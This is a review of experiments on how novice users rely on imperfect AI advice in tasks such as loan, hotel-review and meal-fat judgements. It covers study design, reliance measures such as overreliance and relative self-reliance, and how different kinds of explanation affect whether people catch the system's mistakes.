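# How novice users decide with imperfect AI advice: experiments on explanation type, error rate and task performance

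## How a study with novice users is run

Banks, courts and hospitals use computer systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. For instance, a lending system predicts that an applicant will not repay, and a loan officer then approves or refuses the loan. The recommendations are sometimes wrong, so this works well only if the person follows the good ones and overrules the bad ones. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on how people manage this, many of which test whether explaining the recommendation helps.

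Most participants in these experiments are novice users, people without training or professional experience in the decision task. Researchers usually recruit them online. Each participant works through a series of cases. In each case, the AI system gives advice by recommending an answer, and the participant then gives the final answer. Some participants see an explanation with the advice, while others see the advice alone (AI-only advice). Researchers compare the two groups to measure the effect of the explanation. They also check the final answers against the truth and count how often people accepted wrong advice (overreliance) or rejected right advice (underreliance).

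Small choices in a study's set-up can change those counts. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged researchers to describe their participants, instructions, procedures, tasks, conditions and measures as fully as experimental psychologists do.

### Participants, tasks and pay

Researchers choose novices mostly for practical reasons. Specialists are hard to recruit and often have to be invited to a laboratory or a dedicated session, whereas a crowdsourcing website supplies hundreds of people quickly. Nearly half of the studies in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments on explanations, recruited non-experts this way. Studies need many participants because researchers divide them among several conditions and look for modest differences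 between the conditions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, and found an average of about 309 participants, which is fewer than 80 per condition if a study has four conditions.

Novices can only do tasks that need no training. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues wanted tasks that the general population could reason about, that were too hard for people to do very well unaided, and that took no more than a couple of minutes per decision. In one of the two tasks they chose, participants judged from a census profile whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the other, participants guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

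Studies in the wider field use many different tasks. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers in which participants predicted rearrests, approved loans, spotted fake hotel reviews and prescribed medicine to fictional aliens, among other tasks. They also found that researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available for it. Predicting rearrest is popular largely because the records are public, and many participants who make these predictions have never worked in a court.

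Lai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In the first, human judgement determines the correct answer, as when people label what a photograph shows. People already do these tasks well, so advice can do little more than catch lapses of attention. In the second, the correct answer depends on events outside anyone's judgement, such as whether a borrower repaid. A system may find patterns there that people miss, and in the fake-review experiments unaided people did little better than chance. Researchers mostly choose the second kind because advice can help. However, people who find a task hard may rely on the system more from the outset, and the results may not carry over to settings where the person is the better judge.

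Payment has to substitute for the consequences of a real decision, since nobody in the experiment is refused a loan or sent to prison. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments with crowdworkers, published up to late 2023. Researchers reported base pay in 83 of them and a bonus in 52, most often for accuracy. One team paid $2.50 plus 5 cents for each review that a participant labelled correctly. Another paid $1, plus $5 if the participant's accuracy passed 65%. A third added 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

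Participants on flat pay can finish sooner for the same money by accepting all of the AI's advice, and researchers would then record their lack of effort as overreliance. Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how pay might have affected the findings. Few studies have tested this directly, and their results differ. One team found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to laypeople's trust in a model. The two teams used different tasks and measured different things, so the effect of pay remains largely unknown.

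### Wrong advice and where it comes from

Some of the advice has to be wrong so that researchers can tell plain obedience from appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the system were always right, a participant who weighed each recommendation would produce the same record as one who clicked "accept" without reading.

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a system's advice because it comes from a machine they consider superior. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because an algorithm produced it, even when it would have improved their answers.

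A good system makes few mistakes, so researchers have few chances to observe overreliance. Chen and colleagues therefore over-sampled cases that their models got wrong. Their income model was right on 80.8% of the test data and their biography model on 75.4%, but each participant saw 16 cases, 6 of which the model had got wrong. This made the error rate, the share of cases with wrong advice, 37.5% for participants. The team chose not to train a worse model instead because its mistakes and explanations would not resemble those of a system people would actually use. The drawback of over-sampling is that the accuracy participants experience no longer matches the model's accuracy in ordinary use. If researchers also tell participants an accuracy figure (the stated accuracy), they have to decide which of the two to give.

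Researchers can instead simulate the system without a model, writing the advice themselves and fixing in advance which cases it will get wrong. Researchers call this "Wizard of Oz". Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis counted, 7 used simulated systems and 15 used real ones. Simulation lets researchers set the exact error rate, choose the kind of mistake and change the style of explanation while keeping everything else the same. But Lai and colleagues warn that it is hard to invent mistakes that look like a real model's. A participant who rejects an absurd invented error may still accept a trained model's plausible ones, so a low overreliance figure from a simulated system should be interpreted in light of the errors the researchers wrote.

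After the researchers settle the advice, they choose what to show beside it. The main kinds of explanation are easiest to tell apart when they are applied to the same case. The case used here is an application that the system advises a bank to refuse.

| Explanation | What it shows | On the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Which parts of the input counted for or against the advice | A long bar beside "low income", a short one beside "late payments" |
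| Example-based | Similar past cases and their outcomes | Two earlier applicants with similar finances, neither of whom repaid |
| Counterfactual | What change in the input would have changed the advice | "With $10,000 more income, the advice would be to lend" |
| Written | Reasons in ordinary sentences, today usually from a language model | "The income is low for a loan of this size, and two recent payments came late" |

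### Advice first or answer first

Researchers also have to decide when the advice appears. The simpler option is to show it from the start. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes a typical session of this kind. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them a tutorial and five practice cases with the correct answers. Each participant then decided 15 cases with the advice and an explanation in view, and finished with a survey.

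This is close to how people would use such a system at work, but it doesn't show what the participant would have answered alone. Someone whose final answer matches the advice may have changed their mind or already held that view, and the record is the same in both cases. Researchers can only estimate how often people changed their minds, using a separate group that gets no advice, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a method for doing so. Suppose that 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the system about one applicant, while only 10% of the people who saw the advice do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate for that case is 75%. This group estimate cannot identify which people changed their minds.

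In some studies, participants answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people make 50 predictions this way, after a short quiz that checked, among other things, whether they understood that they could change an answer. This design lets researchers see every change of mind, identify the initial disagreements between participant and system, where reliance makes a difference, and measure how accurate participants are without advice.

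Giving an answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat it. According to the summary of earlier work in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident, but they are more prone to anchoring, where an early piece of information pulls the final judgement towards it. Answering first reduces overreliance on wrong advice. Among experts, it may reduce reliance too far, so that they use the advice less even when the system is more accurate than they are.

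The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In an experiment on clinical images, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it. This is consistent with an earlier result from Buçinca and colleagues, but Fogliato and colleagues had detected no difference with a similar set-up. On balance, overreliance measured in an answer-first experiment is probably somewhat lower than it would be if the same people saw the advice from the start.

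Most experiments that objectively measure appropriate reliance now have participants answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis, who included only papers with such measures, found this order in 20 of their 22 experiments and advice shown at once in only 4 (some papers contain both). Their selection criteria favored the answer-first order, because several of the measures require a first answer. Lai and colleagues, who covered a wider range of studies in 2021, described showing advice at once as typical.

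Chen and colleagues used a design between these two. Their participants decided all 16 cases alone, and later went through the same 16 in a new order with advice and explanations. This gave the team a first answer for every case without asking for it just before the advice appeared. Many participants did not notice that the cases were the same or could not recall their first answers, which made them less likely to simply repeat those answers.

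### One condition or several

In a between-participant design, each participant sees only one kind of explanation, and researchers compare the groups. They assign participants to conditions at random so that skill and diligence balance out on average. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) used this design with four conditions for a fact-checking task, and the control group saw only the system's final advice. What participants learn from one kind of explanation can't affect how they respond to another. However, the design needs many participants, because people differ a good deal in ability and those differences make the effect of an explanation harder to detect.

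In a within-participant design, each person sees several conditions and serves as their own comparison. Chen and colleagues needed only 26 people, each of whom used feature-based explanations for 8 cases and example-based ones for another 8. Most of the 26 had experience with machine learning, so they were new to the task more than to AI. The weakness of this design is that the order of conditions can affect the results. People tire, they improve with practice, and a participant who has been shown past cases may keep thinking about them after the display changes. Chen and colleagues took the usual precaution of randomising which explanation came first.

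A study can also combine the two designs. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for diabetics. They answered each question alone, then with only the AI's advice, then with the advice and one of six forms of support. Each form was given to 18 people. The comparison between forms is clean, but the groups are small. The comparison between stages is weaker because the support always came on the third look at a question, and a third look may improve an answer by itself.

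### A loan session from start to finish

In a hypothetical session, researchers take 100 past loans with known outcomes and ask participants to predict, yes or no, whether each applicant will repay. They simulate the AI system and fix its advice in advance so that it is right for 80 applicants and wrong for 20, in random order, which gives an error rate of 20%. They truthfully tell participants that the system is right 80% of the time. One hundred cases is more than most people would sit through, but it makes every count in the example a percentage as well.

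A novice user signs up online, reads a tutorial, passes a short quiz and tries five practice loans with the answers supplied. She will earn a fixed sum plus a few cents for each correct final answer. In her condition, she answers each case first and then sees the system's advice with a feature-based explanation. The first applicant earns $38,000, wants to borrow $12,000 and has paid late twice. She answers "yes". The system then advises "no", with a long bar beside the income, and she switches to "no". The applicant defaulted, so she has accepted right advice. A few cases later she again switches from "yes" to "no" on the system's advice, but this applicant repaid, so her switch is overreliance. She learns neither outcome, because the researchers give no outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case) after the practice loans.

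At the end, the researchers have her first answer, the advice, her final answer and what the borrower did for each loan. Her first answers were right for 60 applicants, and the system's advice was right for 80. Because the question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. They could both be wrong about the same applicant anywhere from 0 to 20 times, and these totals aren't enough to determine how often that happened. She would have finished with 80 correct answers if she had followed all the advice and 60 if she had ignored it.

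## Measuring reliance and task performance

If the participant's errors in the loan session are independent of the system's, both are right on 48 of the 100 applicants, only the system is right on 32, only the participant is right on 12, and neither is right on 8. If she also keeps her first answer whenever the advice agrees with it, her final score depends on what she does in the 44 cases where she and the system disagree.

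Suppose she switches to the system's answer for 24 of the 32 applicants that only the system got right, and keeps her own answer for 6 of the 12 that only she got right. She finishes with 48 + 24 + 6 = 78 correct answers, which is 18 more than she would have had alone but 2 fewer than the system. If she had kept her own answer for 9 of the 12, she would have finished with 81, one more than the system.

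Agreement is the share of her final answers that match the advice, and final accuracy is the share that are correct. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice she followed, and underreliance is the share of right advice she rejected, so describing appropriate reliance takes at least two numbers. The table applies these measures to four ways she could have handled the disagreements.

| What she does when they disagree | Agreement | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
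|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 56% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Switches for 24 of 32, holds firm for 6 of 12 | 86% | 70% | 10% | 78% |
| Switches for 24 of 32, holds firm for 9 of 12 | 83% | 55% | 10% | 81% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

None of these measures can replace the others. Agreement rises from 56% to 86% as her accuracy improves from 60% to 78%, but then falls to 83% as her accuracy improves again. Overreliance is lowest when she never switches, but she also makes the most mistakes then. Final accuracy is higher when she accepts all the advice (80%) than when she catches six of the system's mistakes (78%), so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss that she had stopped checking.

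Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI system in different roles. When the system acted as a devil's advocate, participants relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. When it recommended an answer, the opposite happened. Measuring only overreliance would have made the devil's advocate role look like a success.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

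In the first row of the table, the participant ignores the advice completely, yet her overreliance is 40%, because she and the system make the same mistake on 8 of the 20 applicants that the system gets wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by leaving out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since those cases can't show whether the advice had any influence.

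They use two ratios for the remaining cases:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

In the session that ended with 78 correct answers, relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. Both ratios have to be reported because a person who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while a person who never switches scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues regard 100% on both as a theoretical goal, since some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

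The ratios also determine whether a person will beat the system. Start from the system's 80 correct answers. The participant gains one each time she rightly holds firm and loses one each time she wrongly does so. This gives 80 + 6 − 8 = 78 in the original session and 80 + 9 − 8 = 81 in the better one. In general, she beats the system if

relative self-reliance × cases only she got right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases only the system got right

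For this formula, Schemmer and colleagues assume, as in the loan example, that people keep their first answer when the advice agrees with it. In practice, someone might abandon an answer that the system has just confirmed, which would change the total.

The team uses "appropriate reliance" more strictly than usual, to mean only human–AI synergy, where the person with advice is more accurate than either the person or the system alone. The session with 81 correct answers meets this standard even though the participant accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

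### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues used their ratios to test feature-based explanations on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a trained model that was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate the model was. Participants answered before seeing the advice. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had counted for or against it, highlighted by weight. Everyone earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

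| | AI-only advice (100 people) | With highlighted words (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised relative AI reliance by about 9 points. The result is borderline. Its p-value is 0.05, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in twenty if explanations had no effect. The small drop in relative self-reliance was well within what chance alone would produce.

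People in the AI-only group switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was good or bad. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret the group's 72% self-reliance as a sign that they could. With explanations, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. The highlighted words seem to have helped them a little in telling good advice from bad, but each ratio has a standard error of about 3 points.

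The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points after AI-only advice and rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant. But the explanation group started out less accurate, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. Neither group was significantly more accurate after advice than before it, so neither group achieved appropriate reliance as the team defined it.

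### How blind acceptance can raise accuracy

Participants in the hotel-review experiment could not have improved by accepting everything, because half of the advice was wrong. The loan participant could have, because the system is better at the task than she is. Imagine that she settles every disagreement by a random draw, without looking at the application again. Switching would correct a mistake in 32 cases and create one in 12, so a random switch is more likely to help than to harm. If she switches half the time, she corrects 16 mistakes and creates 6, and finishes with 70 correct answers instead of 60. If she always switches, she finishes with 80. Her expected final accuracy is

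own accuracy + switching rate × (system accuracy − own accuracy)

This formula holds even if the errors are not independent, because cases that the person and the system both get right or both get wrong contribute equally to their accuracies. The formula implies that when the system is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people switch to its advice more often can raise accuracy without making them better at spotting its mistakes. A persuasive but uninformative explanation would be enough. When the system is less accurate than the person, the same explanation would lower accuracy.

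The participant who finished with 78 correct answers switched to the AI's answer in 30 of 44 disagreements. Switching at random at the same rate would have given her about 74 correct answers. So about 14 points of her 18-point gain over working alone came from switching often, and about 4 came from choosing the right cases.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, make a similar argument for experiments that show the advice immediately. In their hypothetical example, a system is right 70% of the time, and people without explanations accept half of its advice at random and are 50% accurate. One explanation reduces acceptance to 30%, and another increases it to 90%. Both raise accuracy to 60%, but people with the first explanation accept only correct advice, whereas people with the second accept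 all of the wrong advice and reject some of the correct advice. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the two explanations worked equally well.

They also show that rejecting too much advice limits accuracy more severely than accepting too much. If a system is right 90% of the time, only 10 of its 100 recommendations are wrong. Someone who rejects more than 20 must reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones, and will be less accurate than the system. Someone who rejects only 5 can be more accurate than the system if most of those 5 are wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), the journal version, develops the argument further.

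### Relying too much or relying in the wrong cases

The loan participant gave 78 correct answers, fewer than if she had accepted all the advice, which suggests she relied on the system too little. But she accepted 70% of the wrong advice and rejected only 10% of the right advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments and argue that the usual definition combines two separate failings: following the advice too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases.

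To separate them, Guo and colleagues compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. If the loan applications contained enough clues to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would switch 32 times and get 92 answers right. The other 8 would still be wrong, because neither the participant nor the system had the right answer. If the ideal decision-maker could switch only 30 times, as the participant did, the score would be 90. The participant therefore fell 14 correct answers short of the ideal. She lost 2 by switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Real applications would contain fewer clues, so 92 is an upper limit.

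Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people accept too much advice. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept more advice than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Participants therefore needed help recognising which recommendations were likely to be wrong, and a general warning to be more sceptical would have done little for them.

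Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' answers, so participants had almost no chance of beating the system, however good the explanations were. In both reanalyses, the team assumed the most favourable case for the ideal decision-maker, but a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

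### Trust and preference compared with behaviour

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust a system or which explanation they prefer. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best available.

Some studies measure only attitudes toward reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chat interface based on a language model, and measures how willing participants say they are to rely on each for later decisions. This measure suits the comparison because the dashboard uses no AI and participants have no separate recommendations to accept or reject, but it can't be used to calculate overreliance.

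Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether trust and preference predict how well people decide. They showed participants 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The system was wrong about 6 of the 24. Each participant saw two types of explanation, one for each half of the session:

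- Inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals that the system considered similar and whose fat content it knew. These are example-based explanations, and participants had to work out for themselves what the meals had in common.
- Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the system had recognised on the plate. Participants could check the list against the photograph and apply what they knew about those foods.

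Both types of explanation could expose a mistake. When the system confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, its example photographs did not match the plate. When it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, it listed the wrong ingredients.

The team ran two online experiments with these materials. In the first, 183 people did a proxy task, a substitute for the decision the system is meant to support. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. Researchers often use such tasks to test whether people understand a system. In the second experiment, 102 people did the actual task and judged the fat content themselves; 18 had no advice, 19 had the AI's advice alone, and 65 had advice with explanations.

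People's preferences reversed between the two tasks:

| | Inductive (similar meals) | Deductive (ingredient list) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
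| Actual task: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the actual decisions preferred the ingredient lists, although a designer relying on the proxy task would have expected them to prefer the similar meals. With the lists, they also trusted the system more and 68% found it more helpful, but they were worse at catching its mistakes. Because the question had two possible answers, the last row means that overreliance was 52% with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals.

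Overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem. Participants were correct on 46% of the meals without advice, 68% with AI advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations, with no significant difference between the two types of explanation. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so a 15-point difference in those cases had little effect on the total. Even with explanations, participants were no more accurate than the system, which was right 75% of the time.

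Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanations to answer, and 61% said that the ingredient lists took more thought. People may have preferred the similar meals because those were easier to use. In the actual task, people could skip the explanation and accept the advice. The researchers suspect that many did so when shown ingredient lists, which may also have made the system look more competent. This account is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

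In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The team suspects that talking through each decision made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, a common method for studying how people use a system also changes how they use it. But this group was small and differed from the online participants in other ways. Many said mistakes were easier to spot with the similar meals, yet they accepted wrong advice more often when shown those meals, the opposite of the online result.

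The online result is also limited because each participant saw only three mistakes with each type of explanation, and the differences in trust were no more than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, the team repeated both online experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. The findings are good evidence that people can prefer the less helpful type of explanation, but they do not establish that example-based explanations generally help people catch mistakes.

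Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighted words made people switch to correct advice more often, but average trust was nearly identical in the two groups, at about 4.4 out of 7. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but less likely to hold firm against wrong advice. Trust was therefore related to how much advice people accepted, with no sign that those with more trust were better at choosing which advice to accept.

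### What researchers measure now

Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 experiments they examined. Ten studies compare only the advice and the final answer, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two ask whether the system's influence helped or harmed the decision. These approaches can give the same behavior conflicting labels. For example, when a person abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while researchers who study the system's influence call it "beneficial over-reliance".

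Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen report overreliance and only 8 report underreliance, while 10 report relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Twenty also measure opinions, such as trust or confidence. The wider field is probably less thorough, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately, and that some report only whether people did better with the system than without it.

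Even studies that report overreliance may not be comparable, because they calculate it differently. In the loan session with 78 correct answers, the participant accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, so her overreliance was 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the wrong recommendations for which her first answer was right, and she accepted 6 of those 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same 6 by all 44 disagreements, which gives 14%. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the share of advice she accepted (86%) with the share that was right (80%), and would say that she relied on the system slightly too much.

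All of these formulas require a correct answer for each case and a recommendation that people can accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no single correct answer, and that people may use part of it and change the rest. They also found that most studies treat reliance as fixed, although reliance may change as people gain experience with a system.

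## Feature-based, example-based and contrasting explanations

In the loan session, the participant once switched from "yes" to "no" on the system's advice, but the applicant repaid. An explanation could have prevented the switch only if it contained something she could recognise as a sign that the advice was wrong. Each kind of explanation contains different signs, and noticing them requires different knowledge.

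### Four explanations of one mistake

Suppose a loan applicant earns $41,000, wants to borrow $9,000, has worked for the same employer for nine years and has paid late twice, both times six years ago. The system counts late payments but ignores how old they are, so it advises against the loan.

| Explanation | On the screen | What she needs to know to spot the mistake | How it could mislead her |
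|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | A long bar against the loan beside "2 late payments", a short bar in favour beside "9 years in job" | That late payments from six years ago predict little | Late payments sound like a good reason to refuse, so she never checks the dates |
| Example-based | Two similar past applicants, with the system's prediction and the true outcome for each | Whether the applicants are really similar, or just that the system was wrong about both | Both defaulted, for reasons that do not apply to this applicant |
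| Counterfactual | "With 1 late payment instead of 2, the advice would be to lend" | That one old late payment should not decide the matter | She mistakes the system's cut-off for a fact about borrowers |
| Contrastive | "Many people would lend because of the steady job, but the late payments outweigh it" | How much a steady job and old late payments matter | She reads a reason against her correct first answer and gives it up |

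Software usually calculates the bars of a feature-based explanation after the model has made its prediction. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each weight becomes a bar. The weights only approximate the model's behaviour, and only for applications similar to this one. They don't show whether the model is right. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, point out that people can find a mistake in the weights only by comparing them with their own beliefs about the task. A novice may have few beliefs about what makes borrowers default.

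To produce example-based explanations, software turns each case into a list of numbers and finds the past cases with the closest numbers. Some designers instead show prototypes, which are typical members of a category. Designers also have to decide whether to include the system's predictions for the examples. Without them, a participant assessing loan applicants cannot see that the system was wrong about similar applicants.

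A counterfactual explanation shows a small change in the input that would reverse the advice. In an interactive version from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changes. They can test their own suspicions this way, but they still have to know which changes should matter.

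A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one answer rather than another, given the same input. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have to change to produce a different answer. People often confuse the two. The distinction is less clear when only two answers are possible, as in the loan task, because the reasons for "no" over "yes" are close to what would have to change for the answer to become "yes".

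### Features and examples with the same participants

Half of Chen and colleagues' 26 participants judged incomes and half judged professions, and all of them saw both feature-based and example-based explanations. The feature-based display for incomes had a bar for each item in the profile, pointing right if the item suggested an income above $50,000 and left if it suggested a lower one. For professions, it showed words in the biography that supported the advice in red and words that counted against it in blue. The example-based display showed the two most similar people in the model's training data, with the system's prediction and the true answer for each. Copying the true answer for the most similar person would have given only 63% accuracy on incomes and 60% on professions, so participants had to think about the examples to gain much from them.

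Alone, participants were right about 61% of incomes and 60% of professions. With features they reached 61% and 64%, and with examples 71% on both tasks. The system was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people with examples achieved human–AI synergy. The team's detailed counts, added up over both tasks, show where the difference arose:

| Correct answers | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|
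| Right advice, before seeing it | 95 of 130 | 88 of 130 |
| Right advice, after seeing it | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Wrong advice, before seeing it | 31 of 78 | 38 of 78 |
| Wrong advice, after seeing it | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

When the AI's advice was right, people finished with the same number of correct answers whether they saw feature-based or example-based explanations. When the advice was wrong, they lost a net 15 correct answers with feature-based explanations and 4 with example-based ones.

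Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the team identified three kinds of intuition that led participants to overrule the system. One was intuition about the task outcome, or a sense of what the answer should be. For example, a participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money ignored the system's advice about one. People with only a weak sense of the answer tended to accept the advice unless they found something wrong with the explanation. Highlighted words seem to have weakened this intuition further, since some participants scanned the colours instead of reading the biography.

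Participants also had intuitions about the features, such as whether age should count for more than education, and used these to look for faults in the system's reasoning. On six occasions, people with feature-based explanations abandoned a correct answer that the system had just confirmed, mostly because they disagreed with a trivial detail such as the exact weight of a feature. Nobody who saw example-based explanations did this. People could also learn about new features from examples. One participant learned from a similar biography that an organisation was connected with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

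The third intuition concerned the system's limits. People suspected that the system was wrong if it had also been wrong about both examples. This happened in 23 cases, and the advice was wrong in all of them. Participants gave the correct final answer in 20 of the 23, compared with 14 of the other 55 cases with wrong advice. Some of this success came from their own knowledge, since they had already answered 15 of the 23 correctly on their own, but they also corrected 7 of the 8 that they had first got wrong. Feature-based explanations contained a weaker sign of error, bars that nearly balanced each other, and participants rarely noticed it.

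This matters for novices because they don't need to know much about incomes to see that a system failed on two similar people. Chen and colleagues expected people with little knowledge of the task to benefit most from this sign. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 44% to 53% with examples, but five people are too few to confirm this. The experiment also had no group that received AI advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether feature-based explanations made people accept more wrong advice than they would have without one. The participants' experience with machine learning may also have made them quicker to recognise a failing model.

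### Rules and examples for insulin doses

The display in Chen and colleagues' experiment could reveal the system's past mistakes. The examples in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) worked differently. Healthy volunteers imagined they had type 1 diabetes and decided before a meal whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A simulated system gave them advice with one of two types of explanation or none.

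For a lower dose on a cold day, a typical example-based explanation would describe a similar day when the same advice had proved correct and a much hotter day when a normal dose had. The rule-based explanation would give the temperature at which the advice would have changed, making it a counterfactual explanation stated as a rule. The team called both contrastive because each compared the advice with an alternative. They expected rules to help people understand the system and examples to persuade them to follow it, since every example showed a past success.

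Each of the two experiments had 45 participants, divided among the three conditions. The first tested understanding by asking people to predict the system's advice in 30 new situations. In the second, people first made 18 practice decisions with outcome feedback, and a third of the advice they received during practice was wrong. They then made 30 more decisions, and the team counted how often they followed the advice and how often they were right.

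The researchers created the wrong advice by shifting some of the system's cut-offs. For instance, the correct dose went up when the temperature exceeded 26°C, but the system raised it only above 31°C. On a 28°C day, a rule could therefore show the faulty cut-off, but participants would recognise the fault only if they had worked out the true cut-off from the practice cases.

Rules improved understanding slightly. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither made their decisions more accurate than no explanation did. The researchers suggest that both gave details about a single decision without the reasons behind it, such as why heat affects the dose. With about 15 people per condition, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is plausible, because people can learn to predict a system's advice without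 learning when it is wrong.

### Text, charts and highlights

Van der Waa and colleagues distinguish an explanation's style, which is how it structures information, from its form, which is how it presents that information. A designer can show the same feature weights as a paragraph, a bar chart or coloured cells in a table. If one experiment presents feature-based explanations as bar charts and another presents example-based explanations as text, a difference in their results could come from the style or the form.

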